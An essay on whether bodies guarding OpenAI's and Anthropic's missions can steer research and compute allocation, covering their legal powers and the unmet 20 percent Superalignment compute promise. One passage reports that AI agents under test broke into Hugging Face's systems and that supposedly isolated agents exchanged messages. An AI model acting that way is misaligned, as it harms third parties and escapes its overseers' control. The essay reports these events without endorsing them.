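# Why the power to fire a CEO cannot steer an AI lab's research portfolio

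## The claim and the background it needs

A few of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems answer to a mission-lock body, which is a board, trust or foundation with legal powers to hold a company to its stated mission when commercial pressure conflicts with it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a nonprofit foundation for this purpose, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a trust. These bodies' best-known power is to replace a company's leaders, which they can do quickly. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, over a video call. Microsoft, a major investor, got one minute's warning, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*. But a board with this power may have no say in whether a safety team gets its chips next quarter.

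One argument about AI governance is that power over who runs a lab gives little or no power over what the lab works on, and therefore little influence on which safety research gets done.

### Labs, compute and the research portfolio

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build, and usually sells access to them. Its scarcest input is compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialised chips) it uses to train, test and run those models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes progress in machine intelligence mainly to growing computational power. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recounts that OpenAI drew this lesson around 2017, sought far more compute than it had planned on, and narrowed its research to a few directions that would improve with scale. Compute is still limited, so giving chips to one project leaves fewer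 for others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists compute among the constraints on progress and says it may matter more as AI agents take over the writing of code.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. Pachocki divides it into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment concerns whether a model tries to do the task it is given, follows instructions in the right order of priority and works well with people. Value alignment concerns whether it holds to general principles such as honesty when its objectives are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar. He calls work on goal alignment extremely relevant in practice, and says he generally means value alignment when he speaks of the long-term importance of alignment research.

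That division matters for overseeing a lab because some alignment research pays for itself, so a company would fund it even without a mission. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, was key to the early AI assistants. Long-horizon research is more vulnerable to cuts because its benefits are expected only years later and it does nothing for the next product. A lab could raise its total spending on alignment while its long-horizon work shrank, and an overseer who saw only the total would miss the change.

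A lab's research portfolio is its set of research projects and the share of compute and researchers each one gets. It also includes decisions not to pursue something. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research with more effort, but does not prioritize this because he and his colleagues consider automated alignment research and self-improving AI more urgent. To steer the portfolio, a mission-lock body would have to influence such choices about which directions to pursue and how many resources to give each.

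### Why some labs have a mission-lock body

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that the research would need very large sums, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary that had capped profits and was controlled by the nonprofit. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school, quoted in Confino (2023), *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, says the purpose was to limit the financial upside and "keep close control over the social implications of this technology". Microsoft had put $13 billion into the company by 2023 but had no seat on the board. OpenAI's investors could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked, as investors in an ordinary company usually can.

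Both OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This gives directors room to turn down money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. A public benefit corporation's directors could have weighed other factors. But experts in the same article say that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. A duty to balance interests does not determine how many chips alignment research should get.

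Anthropic added its trust to that form. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The pressure the trust is meant to resist grew when Anthropic became a publicly traded company in November 2026. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

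### Who answers to whom

In both companies, the mission-lock body sits at the top of a chain of appointments. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic's trust elects and removes a majority of that company's directors. In each company, the directors form the operating board, which employs the chief executive. The chief executive chooses the heads of research, who divide compute and staff among teams. A trustee who wants more long-horizon alignment work therefore has to act through the directors, then the chief executive, then the research managers. OpenAI's chain was shorter in 2023, when the nonprofit's own board dismissed Altman directly.

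The layers are less separate at OpenAI than this outline suggests, since most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the operating board, where they may see budgets and plans that a separate foundation would never see. One exception is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and whom the Foundation has appointed to its board and its safety committee. Few people are better placed to judge a research portfolio, but he is only a non-voting observer on the operating board.

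### The argument, premise by premise

Zvi Mowshowitz, whose AI commentary is widely read, made an early version of the claim in an essay published within days of Altman's dismissal in November 2023. He called it a critical flaw in OpenAI's structure that the board's "only real power" was to hire and fire the chief executive and choose new board members. The board could only choose between firing the chief executive and keeping him. Firing him would be disruptive and expensive, and a chief executive who knew this could make his removal more painful or bet that the board would not dare.

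Mowshowitz was writing about control of the company as a whole. Applied to research, the argument needs further steps:

1. Mission-lock bodies hold only dismissal power (the power to remove a chief executive, directly or by replacing the directors who employ them) and appointment power (the power to choose directors or a chief executive).
2. People below these bodies set the research portfolio, through many small and frequent decisions.
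3. An all-or-nothing power cannot guide decisions of that kind.
4. Using the power costs so much that the threat to use it is weak.

Therefore mission-lock bodies cannot steer the research portfolio.

Premise 1 is a legal claim, which charters, trust agreements and share classes settle. It fits Anthropic's trust fairly well. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the trust's shares carry the right to elect and remove Anthropic directors but no other vote on matters put to stockholders generally. But the premise is a poor fit for a board of directors. Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who has served on many nonprofit boards, points out that a majority of such a board "can do anything", and that approving the budget is among its routine tasks. Mowshowitz's sentence is therefore too strong as a legal claim about the board he was describing,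 and whether it holds in another sense depends on what "real" means.

The claim describes custom. Karnofsky observes in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* that boards rarely vote on anything that does not feel like a rubber stamp, and that members often know almost nothing about the organisation they control. He advises boards to read a budget mainly for the risk of irreversible trouble, such as bankruptcy, and otherwise to stay out of the way. He also quotes, with approval, a rule from the investor Reid Hoffman. On a green light, the chief executive decides and the board advises. A red light means that the board has decided it needs a new chief executive, and yellow is a short period of doubt that must end in green or red. The rule has no light for keeping the chief executive but moving a tenth of the compute to alignment. Directors who follow it have reduced a general legal authority to something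 close to the single move in Mowshowitz's essay, though they could in principle stop following it.

Premise 1 also leaves out some newer powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions as well as choose four of seven directors. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, counts this among the most important powers the nonprofit kept. So the premise is false as it stands. The argument can still work with the narrower premise that no mission-lock body holds budget power, meaning the power to set, approve or reserve particular amounts of money, compute or staff for particular work. Neither a veto over a release nor a seat on an appointments committee is a budget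 power.

Premise 2 is about practice, so only evidence from inside the companies can support it, and some of that evidence is public. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get compute. *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a Core Memory podcast interview, describes him ranking about 300 projects in a lab of 500 people. Larger changes also come from within the company. In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

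A lab's allocation of compute can change within days. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by a further 59.2 percent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI links the shift to researchers finding other uses for compute they could no longer use on Astra. The restriction did not determine those new uses, and a board that meets every few months would have learned of them afterwards.

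Premise 3 makes a logical point, that a board can only keep or fire its chief executive, while a research portfolio involves hundreds of quantities. Taken alone, however, the premise proves too much. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay objected that a manager's power over staff also rests on the ability to fire them, yet nobody concludes that a manager must either fire people or let them do as they like. A threat of dismissal can come with a detailed demand. For example, a board could tell its chief executive to give a fifth of the lab's compute to alignment research or leave. If the chief executive believed the threat, the power to fire would have produced a precise allocation.

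The argument therefore depends on premise 4, which combines an empirical claim with an inference. The empirical claim is that dismissing the chief executive would badly damage the company. The extent of the damage varies by company and over time, depending on how many employees would follow the chief executive out and how outsiders could respond. In 2023, as Confino noted, Microsoft could have withheld the computing resources that OpenAI's technology ran on. The inference is that such damage makes the threat of dismissal weak. A chief executive who delivers eighteen percent when the board asked for twenty can be fairly sure that no board will do that much harm to the company over the difference. If a dismissal would do little damage, the inference fails, and so does much of the argument.

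### No influence, or no fine control

"Cannot steer" can mean two things, and people who argue about mission-lock bodies often mean different things by it. The strong reading is that these bodies have no influence on the research portfolio. The weak reading is that they lack fine control over it, so they cannot set the share that goes to alignment research, correct that share when it drifts, or protect a particular long-term project through a bad quarter.

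Mowshowitz's 2023 essay does not support the strong conclusion. He grants that boards often use the threat of dismissal to take effective control of major decisions, and that at other times the chief executive controls the board. His later view of OpenAI comes closer to the strong conclusion. In his follow-up, *OpenAI #12*, he judges that Altman effectively controls the company and that Altman's assurances that the board can fire him "in practice mean very little". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises a similar doubt because stockholders can apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, so even its power to appoint directors might fail if used against their wishes. Neither argument depends on how labs divide compute, and either could be right even if research budgets were simple and boards understood them perfectly.

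The four premises support only the weak conclusion. To reach the strong one, premise 4 would have to say that the threat of dismissal has no effect at all, and someone would have to show that the several other channels of influence have no effect either. A body that picks the directors has some effect on who becomes chief executive, and a chief executive has a large effect on research. Anthropic states that its trust also advises the board and the company's leaders, and advice can change a budget without any threat behind it. A single clear case of a trust or foundation changing what a lab works on would refute the strong conclusion but not the weak one, because a body can occasionally influence the direction of research without controlling the amounts allocated.

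Even the weak conclusion is serious for long-horizon research, which can lose out without anyone deciding against it. A chip allocation may be delayed one quarter, and two researchers may be lent to a product team the next. Each decision is far too small to justify removing a chief executive, and most would never reach a board.

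## What powers the bodies that guard a lab's mission hold

The argument's first premise is that a body that guards a lab's mission can replace people but cannot set a budget. Whether this is true depends on the lab's charter, share terms and agreements with state officials, which OpenAI rewrote in October 2025 and Anthropic in November 2026. We can compare the two arrangements by asking who at each company has the legal authority to order that a fifth of its compute go to alignment research.

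### OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023

At OpenAI in 2023, the nonprofit's board had that authority. The operating business was then a limited liability company, a form that leaves the owners largely free to agree on who manages it, and the right to manage belonged to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain describes this as full management control, which gave the board the authority it needed to fulfil its duties to the charity's mission. The board could have asked for the compute plan, rejected it and passed a resolution giving alignment research a fifth of the compute. That resolution would have been an instruction to the chief executive, so the board would not have had to threaten anyone.

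The directors could have defended such an order even if it cost investors money. Under OpenAI's structure from 2019 to 2025, profit ranked below the charitable mission, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The nonprofit's stake in the business was about 2 percent, plus a right to any profits above the cap on investors' returns. Premise 1 was therefore false as a matter of law for the board that dismissed Altman.

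### The OpenAI Foundation since October 2025

The restructuring of October 2025 turned the operating business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for commitments, most of which are recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it does, its board alone can appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can also remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same two powers.

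The Foundation alone can appoint directors, but a two-thirds vote of the company's shareholders can also remove one, as Not For Private Gain points out. The other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the ordinary shares, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent, by OpenAI's figures. If the rule counts all of those shares, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have taken Microsoft's votes and about 84 percent of the votes of employees and other investors. Shareholders can therefore put pressure on a director they consider too devoted to the mission, but the Foundation chooses the replacement.

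According to the memorandum, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its governance guidelines or stated mission, liquidate, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares, create other shares that vote on directors, or amend its charter in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a weakening of its own appointment right. These rules protect the Foundation's position at the top of the structure. The list doesn't include budgets, research plans or the division of compute, so the Foundation has no vote on the order for a fifth of compute.

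One clause comes closer to a budget power by requiring OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably requires to support its mission. The memorandum lists advanced research, AI models, related tools and company employees as examples. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation might use this clause to borrow researchers and models for its own alignment work, and it could at least argue for compute, which the memorandum does not name. But the clause covers only what the Foundation needs for its own activities. The company would still decide its own research portfolio, and nothing in the memorandum would stop it from cutting its alignment work by the amount the Foundation had taken over.

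Under another commitment, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, and must disregard stockholders' financial interests. If the share of compute that goes to alignment research counts as a safety issue, a director could not vote against a larger share on the ground that it would reduce profits. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026. Even if that phrase covers compute allocation, the rule only governs what directors may consider when a research budget comes before them. It does not require anyone to submit one, and reasonable directors who cared only about the mission could still disagree about whether alignment should get a tenth or a third of compute.

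The overlap between the two boards complicates this legal picture. When the restructuring took effect, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, was the only Foundation director without a vote on the company's board. The memorandum required a second such director within a year, and *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) names Christiano as the second. The other Foundation directors can do as company directors what they cannot do as Foundation directors, including changing the budget.

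The same overlap gives them two sets of loyalties. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But she says of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation itself now has a financial interest too, through its 26 percent stake and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed where caution would serve the public better. The same incentive would favour research that helps the next product over research that takes a decade to produce benefits.

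Altman sits on the Foundation's board, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the other members as largely deferring to him. The attorneys general tried to address the divided loyalties of directors who serve on both boards by requiring them to take annual training from outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer.

### Anthropic's trust before the public offering

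Anthropic started with a stockholder-owned public benefit corporation and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a special kind of stockholder meant to guard its mission. In 2023, the Trust received a new class of shares, Class T, which let it elect and remove a growing number of directors, set to reach a majority within four years.

By early October 2026 the board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's account based on the company's charter. Holders of common stock elected two directors, holders of preferred stock (the outside investors) elected one, and the Trust elected four. The Trust was therefore entitled to a majority, but one of its seats had been vacant since May, which left three Trust-elected directors and three others. The chief executive had the casting vote in a tie.

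That casting vote does not apply when the chief executive has a conflict of interest. He would presumably have one in a vote on his own dismissal but not in a vote on compute. If so, the Trust's directors may have had a better chance of removing him that autumn than of outvoting him on a research budget.

The Trust also had a right to advance notice of some major actions. loops gives as examples transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to urge their directors to block the action, but it does not give them a veto. The press has attributed to the Trust a power to stop company decisions, which may be no more than this right to notice.

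How secure these powers were depended on the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter gave other stockholders no way to overrule the Trust, and converting the Trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required its consent, so any override had to be in the trust agreement. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three ways to amend that agreement. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent.

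Anthropic calls this last route a failsafe, justified because the Trust is an experiment that might turn out badly and need correcting. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power, on the theory that the company will by then have more experience and the stakes will be higher. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that the company itself, and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, can also enforce the trust agreement. Its author could not work out what that means in practice, and without the percentages, nobody outside could tell how many investors it would take to strip the trustees of their power.

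### The founders' share and the Trust after the offering

The public offering changed who sits alongside the Trust. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. It announced the price the next day (Anthropic, 2026), with trading due to start on 19 November.

The Trust kept its board majority. It now elects and removes four of the seven directors through a single Class T share, which has no expiry date and no economic value. The important addition is the Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders had no extra voting power before the offering, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it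 Readies for Mega-IPO*.

The 50.1 percent applies to the election of three directors, including the one outside investors used to choose, but not to the election of the Trust's four. The Trust and the founders therefore choose the whole board, and people who buy Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange choose none of it as long as most of the founders agree on how to vote. If they don't, the Class F share follows the split among the public's Class A shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which have no votes and are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N.

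The founders apparently cannot overrule the Trust by themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing them to do so together with the employees. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement among several parties. That makes it hard to overthrow the trustees quickly. For research, though, who the parties are matters more than how many there are. The founders include the chief executive and the president, and the employees include everyone who runs a research project. If the trustees tried to impose a portfolio that the lab's own managers and staff rejected, those same people could overrule them.

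The founders' share may do more for long-horizon research than the Trust does. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that this share could shield long-term research from investors who want faster returns, while concentrating authority in a small group. Founders with a majority can ignore a stockholder campaign to cut alignment spending. But if the founders decide to cut it themselves, other stockholders can't stop them, and the Trust's four directors are the only check left.

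The balance will shift when the founders leave. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year. Companies have used such staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers. Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

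None of this gives the trustees a say over compute. Popular AI reports that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy-setting, leaving them to exert influence by choosing directors and giving advice. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-range issues, for example by making sure the company's leaders have reason to evaluate future models for catastrophic risks.

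Long-horizon research fits this division badly because its purpose is as long-range as anything the Trust exists to protect, yet it depends on day-to-day decisions. Even for larger decisions, it is unclear who has the final say. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit rule requiring the company to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

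### How far each body is from a research project

A mission-lock body's wishes reach a research team through a chain of people or bodies, each of which can interpret, dilute or delay them. OpenAI's board in 2023 was three steps from a team, because its wishes went to the chief executive, then the heads of research, then the team. Anthropic's Trust is four steps away because it has to go through the directors first. The OpenAI Foundation is also four steps away when it acts as a foundation, but those of its directors who also serve on the company's board can skip a step by acting as company directors.

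The table compares the three bodies with an operating board.

| Power | OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | OpenAI Foundation, since October 2025 | Anthropic's Trust, since November 2026 | Operating board of either company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint | Its own members and the chief executive | Every company director | Four of seven company directors | The chief executive |
| Remove | The chief executive and fellow directors | Any company director | The four it elects | The chief executive |
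| Halt a release | Yes, as manager | Yes, through its safety committee | No known right of its own | Yes |
| Inspect | Anything, as manager | What the company's board sees, through the committee's chair; research and staff on reasonable request | Advance notice of certain major actions, under the pre-offering charter | Company records and management reports |
| Budget | Yes | No, apart from resources for its own work | No | Yes |
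| Steps to a research team | Three | Four | Four | Three |

The largest change is from the first column to the second. In 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged a general right to manage for a list of specific rights. Not For Private Gain calls this a significant downgrade in control, though much better than the company's original proposal. The nonprofit lost authority over the budget to the operating board, while Anthropic's Trust never had authority over Anthropic's budget.

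### Section 141(a) and the power over budgets

The main legal objection to premise 1 rests on the last column. Both companies are Delaware corporations, and section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board. A board normally delegates the daily work to executives but keeps its authority. It may demand a breakdown of compute by project, refuse to approve the annual plan, or resolve that a fifth of the chips go to alignment research. On this view, those who oversee a lab can do more than hire and fire. Four directors elected by the Trust could pass the alignment resolution by four votes to three.

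The objection is correct about operating boards but not about the bodies above them, because the rule that gives directors authority over the business also withholds it from stockholders. The Foundation and the Trust have power over directors because they hold special shares. They choose the directors but cannot order them to adopt a budget, and a director elected by the Trust owes duties to Anthropic as a company. If the directors refuse to reserve the fifth, the trustees can argue with them or replace them.

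But replacing a director is much less disruptive than dismissing a chief executive. Staff are unlikely to resign in large numbers over the loss of a part-time director, and the Trust could in principle keep replacing its four directors until it had a majority for the budget it wanted. This weakens the argument more than the text of section 141(a) alone does, because it gives a determined trust an indirect way to get a specific allocation without threatening the chief executive's job. The route is slow, and trustees who took it would in effect be setting strategy, which they have no authority to do under the prospectus. They would also risk provoking the founders and employees into using their power to overrule the Trust.

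Delaware's Section 141(a) also allows a company's charter to provide for something other than direction by the board. The memorandum between OpenAI and California cites the section as the basis for the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues. Neither company has used this exception to give its mission-lock body a vote on compute.

Premise 1, in its narrow form, is therefore true in law for a trust or foundation whose only power over the company's business is to elect and remove directors. Anthropic's Trust clearly fits this description. The OpenAI Foundation comes close, but it may also claim resources for its own work. The premise is false in law for an operating board, as it was for OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023. For such a board, it can be true only in practice, if the directors have the authority to change a research budget but lack the time or knowledge to use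 it.

Some evidence suggests this is the situation at OpenAI, although it concerns safety oversight, not budgets. The Foundation's safety committee consists of part-time directors, and without staff they would depend on what management chooses to report. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff devoted to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give out grants. The Foundation had also yet to appoint its own chief executive.

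In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As early as May, an OpenAI team had noticed that agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about such failures before the attack. If warnings of that kind may not reach the directors, news that an alignment team is gradually losing compute is even less likely to. Kolter has the right to see everything the company's board sees, but that board also depends on management's reports.

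The public evidence is even thinner for Anthropic. According to KSL, its board has a two-member safety and risk committee, but the committee's existence does not show whether its members have ever asked how the lab divides its chips. Aprill observes that companies do not have to publish much about how they govern themselves. Board minutes in which directors changed a research programme's share of compute would show that their legal authority works in practice, but neither company has published any such minutes.

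## Who divides a lab's compute and researchers, and what became of a 20% promise

Company law determines who may divide a lab's compute. The argument's second premise is that, in practice, people below the mission-lock body divide it. OpenAI is the best place to test this premise because its executives have described how they allocate chips, and because in 2023 the company publicly promised a fifth of its compute to one kind of alignment research. Outsiders can compare that promise with what people close to the research say it received.

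### How OpenAI allocates compute

In 2025, according to OpenAI's executives, Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, the head of applications, decided how much of the company's compute went to research and how much to products. The two heads of research, Pachocki and Chen, then divided the research share among projects.

Chen described that work to Core Memory in December 2025. Every one to two months, he and Pachocki try to understand each of the lab's roughly 300 projects as well as they can, then rank them again. That amounts to between 1,800 and 3,600 judgements on individual projects a year. Chen wants staff to learn the lab's priorities from the ranking, and he regards the allocation of compute as another way to communicate them. He said the hardest decisions concern projects that the lab can't fund right now. He agreed with his interviewer that people do what they can to get chips from him, including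 "backroom deals".

This procedure isn't designed to favour short-term work. Chen said that exploratory research gets more compute than training the finished models does. His example was OpenAI's bet on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. He said the bet was very unpopular when the company made it more than two years earlier. A lab can evidently fund long-term research if its research heads believe in it. But Chen was talking about the search for the next way to make models more capable, which brings in money if it succeeds. He gave no figure for long-term alignment research.

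Some of the people involved have since changed, though Pachocki was still chief scientist in September 2026. That month, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* Pachocki's view that labs may need to slow down as AI automates more research and monitoring becomes less reliable. Simo's job had grown well beyond applications by April, when Fortune (2026) described a company split in two, with Simo overseeing much of the core business and Altman concentrating on research and compute. She left in July after a medical leave but remains an adviser (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, has since become more involved at every level of the company. He may have taken over Simo's part in dividing compute between research and products, but that is a guess based on his wider role.

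Altman sits on the Foundation's board, so one director does help set the portfolio in outline. But he does so as chief executive, and the executives describe no role for the other directors in deciding the split between research and products or in ranking projects.

### Two decisions of 2026

Early in 2026, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved its seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team was meant to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person in all areas) benefits all of humanity. Altman had announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead it. When the team closed, Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist". By August, he and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had left the company.

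Platformer attributes the decision to OpenAI without naming a person, and reports no role for the board. The team was not mainly an alignment research group, so its closure is little evidence of how alignment research fares against other research. It is better evidence about the board, because a foundation set up to protect the mission had more reason to be involved with this team than with any other in the company. But moving seven people is the kind of change managers make without asking directors, and nothing published suggests that they asked.

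Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, changed direction on its own initiative. On 3 December 2026 it shifted its focus from explaining networks fully to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Tools that do this translation are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs in production, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

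A safety team at a newly listed company shortened its research horizon. Its stated reasons are scientific, and the new work is still safety work. The change looks like the kind that worries people who want mission-lock bodies to protect long-horizon research, but a short horizon can be the more cautious choice. If very capable models are a year or two away, a full theory of neural networks that takes ten years will come too late to help with them.

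A trustee who disagreed would have had to tell specialists that they had misjudged their own field. The trustees would also have had to hear about the plan in time, and the update does not mention them or the directors.

### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a member of OpenAI's board, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a plan to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of compute to find out how to align stronger systems.

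The plan therefore depended more on chips than on people. Leike told Filan (2023) that month, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the team had about twenty members, might reach thirty by the end of the year, and would probably never exceed a hundred. He wanted to "turn compute into alignment". For example, a lab could use more compute to run AI assistants that help people find mistakes in a model's work, or automated methods that examine the inside of a large network. Once the automated researcher existed, the lab could do more research by adding chips.

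OpenAI promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" in the opening lines of the announcement. Leike told Filan that the figure had to be large enough to show OpenAI was serious, but not so large that people would doubt whether the company could still train frontier models. He thought the commitment was the largest investment anyone had made in alignment, and plausibly more than all the others combined.

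The promise also helped OpenAI keep its staff. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length. They put the potential value of the promised compute at more than a billion dollars, and Leike told them that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". They also report that Altman had been talking in the spring of 2023 about endowing a prize before he switched to arguing for a team inside the company. Unlike an endowment, which would have set money aside, a team inside the company had to get its resources through the company's budget.

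A few weeks after the announcement, Leike told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the pledge was a sign of OpenAI's seriousness, since nobody had forced the company to make it. But because the pledge was voluntary, nobody outside management had a clear right to enforce it. When Filan asked what would happen if the team missed its four-year goal, Leike said the team would have to tell the public.

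### What the 20 percent was a percentage of

OpenAI's announcement left open who would get the compute. The opening lines mentioned the new team and then promised the 20 percent to "this effort". Further down, OpenAI promised it to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute. Leike read the promise broadly before any dispute arose, telling Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team", since a group good at scaling might take up the team's methods and use much of the compute.

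The promise covered a fixed amount of compute. Leike defined "secured to date" as all the compute that OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. A fifth of that was a lot in 2023, but it would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If a lab doubled its compute every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three. One of Wiblin's listeners raised this worry, and Leike replied that the right comparison was with other investments in alignment, not with spending on capabilities. When Filan asked whether the proportion would hold as new chips arrived, Leike said it depended, because the team might need less than 20 percent, or it might need more and "have to go back and ask for more". He was optimistic that a good plan would get it.

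OpenAI did not say how fast it would hand over the compute either. It promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said that nobody told the team what this meant. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk of the commitment in the fourth.

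### What the team received

Half a dozen people who knew the Superalignment team's work told Kahn, an editor at Fortune, that the team never got anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's compute came from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects, but Kahn's sources said that the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests.

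Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The New Yorker reported two years later that, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, the team had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. One researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If this account is accurate, an executive was able to set aside the company's public promise in a conversation with a team leader.

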